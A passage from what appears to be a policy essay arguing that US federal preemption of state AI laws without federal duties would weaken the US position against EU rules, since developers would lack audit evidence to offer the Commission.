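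That conclusion depends on the EU enforcing its rules and changing what companies do elsewhere. If the rules affected only products in Europe, they would be an ordinary condition of selling there. The US would also find it harder to resist the EU's rules if Congress preempted state laws without setting federal duties, because it would have no system of its own to offer as an equivalent. A developer that had passed a demanding federal audit could reasonably ask the Commission to accept the same tests, while one with no federal duties would have much less evidence to offer.
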